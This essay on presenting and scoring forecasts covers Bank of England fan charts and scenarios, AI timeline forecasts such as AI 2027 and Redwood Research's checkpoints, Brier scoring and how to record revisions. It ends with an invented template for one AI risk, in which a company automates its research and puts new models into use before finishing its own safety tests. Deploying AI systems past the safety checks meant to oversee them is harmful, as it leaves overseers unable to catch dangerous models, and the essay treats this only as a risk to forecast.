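The Bank of England has tried several answers to the same question. For years it showed its inflation forecast as a fan chart, a central line surrounded by shaded bands that widen into the future. Inflation should fall inside the fan 90% of the time. After inflation rose far above its forecasts, the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review the Bank's methods.

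In his April 2024 report, Bernanke said the Bank of England's fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations", received little public attention and "should be eliminated" (quoted in MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*). City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* noted that the fans had been getting wider as uncertainty grew. Bernanke wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and to publish alternative scenarios regularly. The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve of his recommendations.

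Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the Bank would keep its fan charts "for now", with the width set by its past errors. The committee that sets interest rates would describe the balance of risks in words. So when the committee judged in July 2026 that inflation was more likely to be above the central projection than below it, the Bank did not adjust the fan to show this. The fan shows readers how large the Bank's errors have usually been, but not which direction the committee thinks is more likely this time.

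In April 2026, with war in the Middle East pushing up energy prices, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) replaced its central forecast with three scenarios.

| Scenario | Energy prices | Knock-on effects on wages and other prices | Peak inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow the futures market | None | A little over 3.5% |
| B | Similar peak, then stay higher than in A | Modest | A little over 3.5% |
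| C | Rise sharply and stay high | Much stronger | Over 6% |

Reporters soon gave the letters meanings. investingLive (2026) called the scenarios mild, moderate and severe. Reuters (2026) labelled A "least inflationary", which was fair, but its summary said households in that scenario would prioritise "spending" where the Bank had written "saving", which reversed the assumption.

In his speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, says that none of the three scenarios was an agreed best guess, although the label "moderate" suggests that the Bank expected B. He worked out that the usual forecast would have fallen between A and B. He also passed on a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former member, that when the number of scenarios is odd, people tend to take the middle one as central. Treating all three as equally likely would have been a worse mistake. Taylor put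 C's energy prices at about the 95th percentile of what traders in oil and gas options expected, so traders saw roughly a one in twenty chance of prices that high, not one in three.

Energy prices and knock-on effects also worsened together across the three scenarios, from A to C, so readers could not tell how much of the extra inflation came from each. Taylor plotted all nine combinations, which showed that energy prices explained most of the difference in the first year, while knock-on effects mattered mainly in the second and third. Nine lines on one chart are much harder to read than three, as he more or less admitted. Anyone writing a set of AI scenarios has the same difficulty, since GO-Science's six uncertainties, with two outcomes each, would give 64 combinations.

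By July the Bank had returned to a central projection, with a scenario on either side. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) warns that the three together do not reflect the full distribution of risks. The central projection put inflation at 3.2% around the end of the year and falling after that. Oil then rose from about $78 a barrel to $108, and in the November edition (2026) inflation was heading for about 5% by the middle of 2027, well above the peak in April's scenarios A and B but below the peak in C. April's set has some merit because it covered the outcome that now looks likely, but a wide enough fan chart would have covered it too and would also have shown how surprising it was.

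Taylor argued for probabilities because people still think in them when a central bank stops publishing them: "Even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there". Staff who write a bad scenario need a central view to compare it with. If the central bank does not publish its own, he warned, markets and commentators will supply one. Taylor was applying to inflation nearly the same argument that Schneider had made 25 years earlier. He suggested giving the public some guidance on how probable the scenarios are, but the Bank has not yet given numerical probabilities.

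Some evidence also suggests that the fan charts were better than Bernanke's remark implies. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, compared them with what happened and found the inflation charts relatively well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell inside the bands about as often as they should. The charts for economic growth did less well, and statistical models beat the Bank at judging extreme outcomes. These findings don't address Bernanke's complaint that the public ignored the charts.

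The Bank can run this check because it publishes a new forecast every quarter and soon sees the outcome. Superhuman AI will arrive at most once, so people forecasting it have less basis for precise probabilities than the Bank has. They should still publish their probabilities, but round them and say that they are personal judgements.

### A year in the title

Both official AI scenario sets have 2030 in their titles, but only as the end of the period they cover, whereas the year in *AI 2027* is when something happens in the scenario. A reader who sees five different futures for 2030 is unlikely to think that the year is the prediction.

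In July 2026, the same team used a year in a third way, as part of a recommendation. *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. In the story, it would have come in 2030 if they had not acted. The team wrote in its announcement that it chose the name "Plan A" because "it's a recommendation, *not* a prediction". They think the plan is plausible enough to aim for, but do not say that it will happen.

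This is much clearer than anything on the front page of *AI 2027* when it came out, but the number in the title is a weak point. Someone who remembers the first title and sees the second in a headline could easily conclude that the team had made its predicted date thirteen years later. The words that prevent this mistake come after the colon, and people tend to leave that part out when they quote a title.

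Early readers of the announcement do not seem to have treated 2040 as a forecast. Tóth Csaba, commenting on the first day, praised the detail but argued that the authors had left their political assumptions unstated. He doubted that politicians would connect AI with China as the plan requires, and asked why the US government would not simply take over the AI companies. He was objecting to it as a plan, because people might not carry it out. Another reader, Harjas Sandhu, found a probable misprint in a footnote about economic growth. But people who comment on the authors' own blog within hours are the least likely to misunderstand them, so these comments are weak evidence of how a newspaper would report the announcement.

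The plan also makes projections, so it can't all be called a recommendation. The footnote that Sandhu queried gives the result of an economic model, in which the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s. The claim that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 is also a projection. If governments adopted the plan and people ended up only twice as rich, the authors could not reply that they had merely been giving advice.

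### One forecast in four formats

Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 believes the following about superhuman AI. All the numbers are invented.

| By the end of | Chance that superhuman AI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% |
| 2027 | 25% |
| 2030 | 50% |
| 2035 | 70% |
| 2060 | 90% |

It has a 15% chance of arriving during 2027, higher than for any other single year, and a 7% chance of arriving during 2030, the median year. The forecaster could put this in a headline in at least four ways. We can compare them by imagining a hundred forecasts on unrelated subjects, all with these same probabilities, and assuming that the probabilities are exactly right.

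| Format | Headline | How many of the hundred would seem wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Named year | Superhuman AI in 2027 | 85 |
| Range | Superhuman AI between 2027 and 2035 | 40 |
| Median with 10% and 90% points | Superhuman AI as likely as not by 2030, with a 10% chance by 2026 and 90% by 2060 | 20 |
| Order without dates | AI will take over coding, then AI research, then everything else | None on the date |

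Critics could fairly blame the 85 apparent failures on the decision to name the year, but not on the underlying forecast. In the other 15 cases, the forecaster would get too much credit because the headline omits how uncertain the date was.

If a forecaster gives a range of 2027 to 2035, nobody can show that it was too early until 2035 has passed. If the AI then arrives in 2037, the published range will be wrong, even though the forecaster always thought there was a 30% chance that the AI would arrive after 2035 or never. People would have a more serious complaint if the AI arrived in 2026 and they were unprepared because they had treated 2027 as the earliest possible date, much as people treat the edge of a hurricane cone as the limit of the danger.

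The third format is the most informative and the easiest to distort. A forecast running from 2026 to 2060 takes a long time to fail, so critics will say it hardly commits its author to anything. The bigger risk is that an editor shortens it to "Superhuman AI by 2030" or "in 2030". The forecast gives only a 7% chance that the AI arrives in 2030 itself, so the shortened median would look wrong even more often than the modal year did. A forecaster who expects the headline to be cut to a single year would do better with the mode.

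Leaving out dates protects the forecaster from all of this. If coding, research and everything else follow in that order, the headline is right whether it takes three years or sixty. This format suits an argument about causes, because readers can dispute the order without arguing about the year. But it doesn't help a government decide whether to prepare now or in 2050, and if AI never gets past coding, the forecaster can keep saying "not yet". People could reasonably blame such a headline for giving no warning when one was needed.

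A fifth version, "One chance in four of superhuman AI by the end of 2027", avoids most of these problems by keeping the early year and giving it a probability. If the year ends without such AI, the forecaster will have given that outcome a probability of three in four. If an editor shortens the title, the number most likely to remain is still the one the authors want people to think about. The title doesn't cover the years after 2027, so the full distribution would have to go directly underneath. It is also duller than *AI 2027*, and fewer people would probably have read the scenario.

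## Stating indicators, conditions and revisions in advance

Nobody can check a forecast of "one chance in four by the end of 2027" until that year is over, and even then a miss proves little. Authors can make a scenario easier to test by saying beforehand what signs to expect along the way and what would make them abandon it.

### What "early 2027" means

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. That November, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, tried to turn this into a testable prediction in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*.

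The comparison with Nobel winners is hard to test, so the post replaces it with three abilities. Powerful AI could carry out AI research with virtually no human help. It could do nearly all the remote work of any one company or laboratory in most scientific fields, and it could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. The July deadline is generous, since the author would normally take "early 2027" to end in April.

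Anthropic also left its probability unclear. In one statement it said "we expect", but in its formal submission it said such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic meant about 50% and put its own figure at 6%. If July 2027 arrives without powerful AI, that outcome will favour the 6% estimate over the 50% one by 94 to 50, or less than two to one. That is weak evidence after such a long wait, so both sides need earlier tests.

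### Checkpoints before the date

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier made a testable prediction that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025. Redwood Research thinks this did not come true and that the share of code written by AI is a poor indicator. Claude was probably already writing most of Anthropic's finished code when the company's staff reported working only 20–40% faster.

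Anthropic had published no expectations for 2026, so the author wrote some on its behalf. The author started from the story in *AI 2027*, in which comparable AI arrives in September 2027. The author judged that AI in October 2025 had reached the story's level for June 2025, then compressed the remaining 27 months into 17 so that the comparable AI arrived in March 2027. In the table, a speed-up of 3 means that AI helps a company as much as if its research engineers did everything, including meetings, three times as fast.

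| Checkpoint | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI usually completes | Later estimates of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 | One day | 1.75 or 4 (April) |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Two weeks | 2 (August) |
| September 2026 | 5 | Many months | About 3.7 (October) |
| December 2026 | Engineering fully automated | All | None yet |

The lower April estimate, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, implies that AI roughly met the March checkpoint. The author had not expected a speed-up of 1.75 until December 2026, so progress was about eight months ahead of that forecast.

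June looks like a miss. The estimate of 2 is Kokotajlo's, from the August update by Lifland and colleagues, and covers only coding.

The September figure requires a calculation. Lifland's team concluded in November, from METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Redwood Research relates overall progress to the speed-up of a company's staff, L, by

overall speed-up = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3.

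The last third is progress from bigger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. For an overall speed-up of 1.7, L is about 3.7. That covers all research staff, and AI helps engineers more than most, so the figure for engineers could be close to 5. But the author also considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, which give values of L from about 11 down to 2.8, so nobody can say whether AI met the September checkpoint.

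The December checkpoint seems much further from being met. In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead each put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 at about 10% or less, though they have since moved their forecasts earlier.

Progress looks different when measured by the length of tasks AI can complete. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April 2026, AI could by March complete about half of the software jobs that would take a person between a month and several years, if they needed few new ideas and the AI could easily check its own work. One of the original milestones for late 2026 was rewriting a whole compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a machine. Claude had already written a compiler almost entirely by itself, though probably an easier one. However, the checkpoints describe typical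 tasks inside AI companies, and the author thought AI did worse on those than on METR's tests.

### Agreeing on the measurement

The higher April estimate in the table, 4, comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff about its new model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not publish the survey question. Redwood Research points out that "four times as productive" could mean that AI helps as much as having everyone work four times as fast, or only as much as having four times as many people. Quadrupling the staff would help much less, because people get in each other's way and many steps have to happen in order. The phrase could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, even though some of that work was worth doing only because AI made it quick.

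The definition has a large effect on the forecast. The author expected an Automated Coder in about four years but would have cut this to 1.3 years if the survey's figure was meant in its strongest sense. An indicator therefore needs an exact definition. It also needs a named person or organisation to measure it, preferably an outside evaluator, because the company itself may have reasons to want a high or low number.

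### Saying how much each result would matter

Redwood Research also said in advance that if AI met the June checkpoint, it would raise its probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%. That would multiply the odds by about 2.8, from 6:94 to 15:85.

The effect of a miss follows from the same numbers. Suppose the author saw a 10% chance of AI meeting the checkpoint, and call the probability after a miss x. The average of the two possible later forecasts must equal the present one, so

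0.06 = 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × x,

which makes x 5%. A miss should hardly change the author's mind, because the author was expecting one.

Someone who began at 50% would have to revise their estimate much more. Suppose they thought AI had an 80% chance of meeting the June checkpoint if powerful AI was coming by early 2027, and a 20% chance otherwise. If AI missed the checkpoint, their estimate should fall from 50% to 20%.

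Redwood Research wrote in 2025 that faster progress than expected would mean shorter timelines, and it did later revise in that direction. In April it raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. It also identified a specific mistake in its forecast, which had assumed that AI's time horizon on easily checked software jobs was only about four times as long as on METR's tests, when it was about 20 times as long.

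The checkpoints' one serious weakness is that Anthropic never agreed to them. If its prediction turns out to be wrong, the company can say it had expected a sudden breakthrough in early 2027 instead of steady progress. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected Anthropic either to update its prediction or to "quietly drop it". Quietly dropping a prediction is much harder for a company that has published its own checkpoints.

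### Writing down the conditions

Forecasters often leave their assumptions about governments and investors vague. Redwood Research said its April forecasts "(mostly? probably?)" ignored any aggressive attempt by governments to slow AI, and added that this might be a mistake. Lifland and colleagues did not make their assumptions clear until August 2026.

Without such a statement, people can mistake a disagreement about politics for one about AI. Before *AI 2027* was published, the forecasting company FutureSearch studied the models behind it and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive, partly because of government intervention and companies' commercial incentives.

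The solution is to give a probability for each set of conditions. These figures are invented.

| What happens | Chance of this | Chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 if it does | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment keeps growing and there is no long pause | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Investment falls sharply | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Governments impose a long pause | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

The forecaster's overall probability is 39.5%, the sum of the last column. Quoting only the 50% would overstate how likely the forecaster thinks automated research is, but leaving it out would hide how much a pause could achieve, which is what a government most needs to know.

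"Sharply" and "long" also need numbers. For example, a long pause could be defined as one that lasts more than three months across the industry. Without such thresholds, a forecaster could use almost any delay to excuse a missed prediction.

### Scoring two forecasters

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to score probability forecasts. Each possible outcome counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible score is 2.

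Suppose Anna is certain that superhuman AI will arrive in 2027, while Ben gives each of the ten years from 2027 to 2036 a 10% chance. If it arrives in 2030, Anna's score is

(1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2,

because she was completely wrong about both 2027 and 2030. Ben's is

(0.1 − 1)² + 9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9.

Ben scores 0.9 whichever of the ten years is correct. Anna scores 0 if the year is 2027 and 2 if it is any other year, so she can expect to get a better (lower) score than he does only if the true chance of 2027 is above 55%.

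This version of the score gives no credit for near misses. Anna gets 2 whether the AI arrives one year late or nine. A scorer can account for closeness by asking instead, for each of the ten years, whether the AI has arrived by the end of that year, and then adding up the squared gaps. Forecasters call the total a ranked probability score.

| Year of arrival | Anna, Brier | Ben, Brier | Anna, ranked | Ben, ranked |
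|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.85 |
| 2028 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.05 |
| 2031 | 2 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.85 |
| 2036 | 2 | 0.9 | 9 | 2.85 |

If the AI arrives in 2028, Ben wins by one method and Anna by the other. The forecasters should therefore choose the method before anyone knows the result.

One event is not enough to tell from either score whether Anna or Ben is better calibrated. Ben is well calibrated if things he gives a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time, which can only be checked over many forecasts. If the AI comes in 2027, Anna may have known something or may have been lucky. She is easier to prove wrong than Ben because she called its arrival that year certain, but few serious forecasters claim certainty.

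Many short-range questions are a better test. Suppose a forecaster gives each prediction an 80% chance when the true chance is 60%. With ten independent predictions, at least eight will still come true about 17% of the time, and the forecaster will look well calibrated. With a hundred, the chance of at least 80 coming true is far below one in a thousand. The questions need to cover different subjects, though, since ten about computing power may all turn out the same way for a single reason. As with World3, a good record on the early years is weak evidence of accuracy later.

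### Keeping a record of revisions

A forecaster who never revises is probably ignoring evidence, but unexplained revisions are hard to trust. Each version should include a date, the new numbers and the reasons for the change, and the old versions should stay online. The record that AI Futures Project published in January 2026 shows why the reasons should be written down at the time. Lifland's median for AGI moved twelve years earlier between July 2022 and January 2024, and he wrote that he had forgotten exactly why. In April 2026, Kokotajlo explained that a new model had impressed him, which is better than no explanation, but readers can't tell from it what would lead him to revise again.

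Newspapers can report each revision as a retreat, as they did that January. People also tend to read a trend into a single change. Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, told 62 Norwegian students about a fictional scientist's forecasts of sea-level rise by 2100. The students expected her next forecast to be about 50 centimetres if she had raised it from 20 to 40, and about 37 if she had lowered it from 60 to 40. In a second study, with 243 Americans, only 10% expected the latest forecast to stay the same.

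Expecting the next revision to go in the same direction as the last is usually a mistake, because a forecaster who knew which way it would go should already have made it. In January, Kokotajlo moved his date later, and a reader who then expected a further delay would have been wrong by April. Kokotajlo and colleagues introduced the April update with the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

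### How audiences judge forecasters who revise

Weather forecasters sometimes avoid revising their forecasts because they fear losing the public's trust. In October 2016 they warned of extraordinary winds in western Washington State, and kept the warning in place even after their models showed the danger falling. The winds never came, and people criticised the forecast as an exaggeration.

*The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency On User Trust* (Burgeno, 2019) tested whether this fear is justified. In one experiment, 363 students used two successive snow forecasts to decide whether schools should close, saw how much snow fell, and then rated their trust from 1 to 6.

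| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Revised before the storm | 3.25 | Not listed |
| Left unchanged | Not listed | 2.96 |
| Average of revised and unchanged | 3.35 | 2.93 |

*The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) found across four experiments that revising a forecast reduced trust less than being wrong did. Overall, revising lowered trust by 0.14 points, while being wrong lowered it by 0.42. Students trusted a forecaster who revised and was right more than one who stuck to a wrong forecast.

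The comparison with AI is imperfect because the students soon found out whether the forecast was right. People reading about superhuman AI may see several revisions before they see any result. The trust that students reported before the storm is therefore more relevant, and revising the forecast also lowered that trust by about 0.14 points, a real but small loss.

The credibility lost by revising advice may be avoidable. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (2021), Gretton, Meyers and colleagues gave 300 people summaries of Covid-19 advice that stressed either how it had changed or how it had stayed the same. Those who read about the changes rated the expertise of public health authorities about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. In a second study, with 1,399 people, this effect disappeared when people first read a short explanation of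 why scientific advice changes.

Admitting uncertainty at the start seems to help too. In the trial reported in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, people trusted a government representative equally after a confident or a cautious announcement about a vaccine. When conflicting information then appeared, trust fell more among those who had heard the confident announcement. But *Quantifying the impact of disclosing uncertainty on adherence to hypothetical health recommendations* found that an early admission of uncertainty made people more willing to accept changed advice if they had been unlikely to agree with it, and less willing if they had been inclined to agree. For AI forecasts, this could mean that caution wins over some sceptics but weakens support among people who were already worried.

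These experiments were about health advice and snowstorms, and none involved a hostile press. They suggest that authors should announce early that the forecast will change, and should not keep an outdated date just to look consistent.

### When to withdraw a scenario

An author can use indicators, conditions and revisions to make a warning impossible to refute, by claiming after the date has passed that a condition failed, that someone measured the indicator badly, or that a later version had already changed the date. This is much harder if the thresholds were public beforehand and someone else applies them. Old versions of a forecast must also still be scored. A forecaster who gave 2027 a 50% chance in 2025, and cut it to 5% in December 2027, should be scored on both forecasts.

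Wide ranges create a related problem because they can take decades to test. In August, Lifland's 90% date for an Automated Coder was October 2070, more than forty years away. Kokotajlo's was April 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance, and Lifland nearly 50%, that no Automated Coder would exist by April 2030 if companies went as fast as they could. That outcome would favour Lifland's forecast by almost five to one, and Kokotajlo could say now how far it would move him towards Lifland's view.

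Authors should withdraw a scenario when its cause occurs and the effect does not follow, but a missed date is a reason to withdraw only that date. In *AI 2027*, automated research leads within months to AI far beyond human ability. If AI did nearly all the research at a leading company for two years and progress barely sped up, its authors should withdraw that account even if every earlier date had been right. World3 would fail the equivalent test if the world had used up three-quarters of its resources and extraction still took only a small share of capital. Nobody can apply that test because nobody knows how large the original stock was, so a withdrawal rule also has to use measurable quantities.

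*From perception to action in public health emergencies* similarly recommends telling people what new evidence would trigger a revision and what they should do differently if that evidence appears. An AI forecaster could state both on a single page.

### A template for one AI risk

The risk in this example is that an AI company automates its research and then improves its models too quickly for safety testing to keep up. The entries are invented, except for the 5% test of automation, which comes from Redwood Research.

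| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | Dismissing all its human researchers would slow a leading company by no more than 5%, and it starts using new models before finishing its own safety tests |
| Probability | 10% by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2035 |
| Conditions | No industry-wide pause of more than three months, and no fall of more than a quarter in yearly spending on AI computing power |
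| If a condition fails | These probabilities no longer apply; after a long pause, the chance by the end of 2029 is 5% |
| Indicator for December 2027 | An outside evaluator's estimate of how many times faster AI makes research staff: above 10 favours earlier dates, below 4 favours later ones |
| Scoring | Twenty short-range questions a year, which an outsider scores |
| Revisions | Every quarter, in either direction, with reasons; old versions stay online |
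| Withdraw the dates if | The conditions hold and the speed-up is still below 4 at the end of 2029 |
| Withdraw the scenario if | Two companies automate their research and, for two years, both finish safety tests before using each new model |
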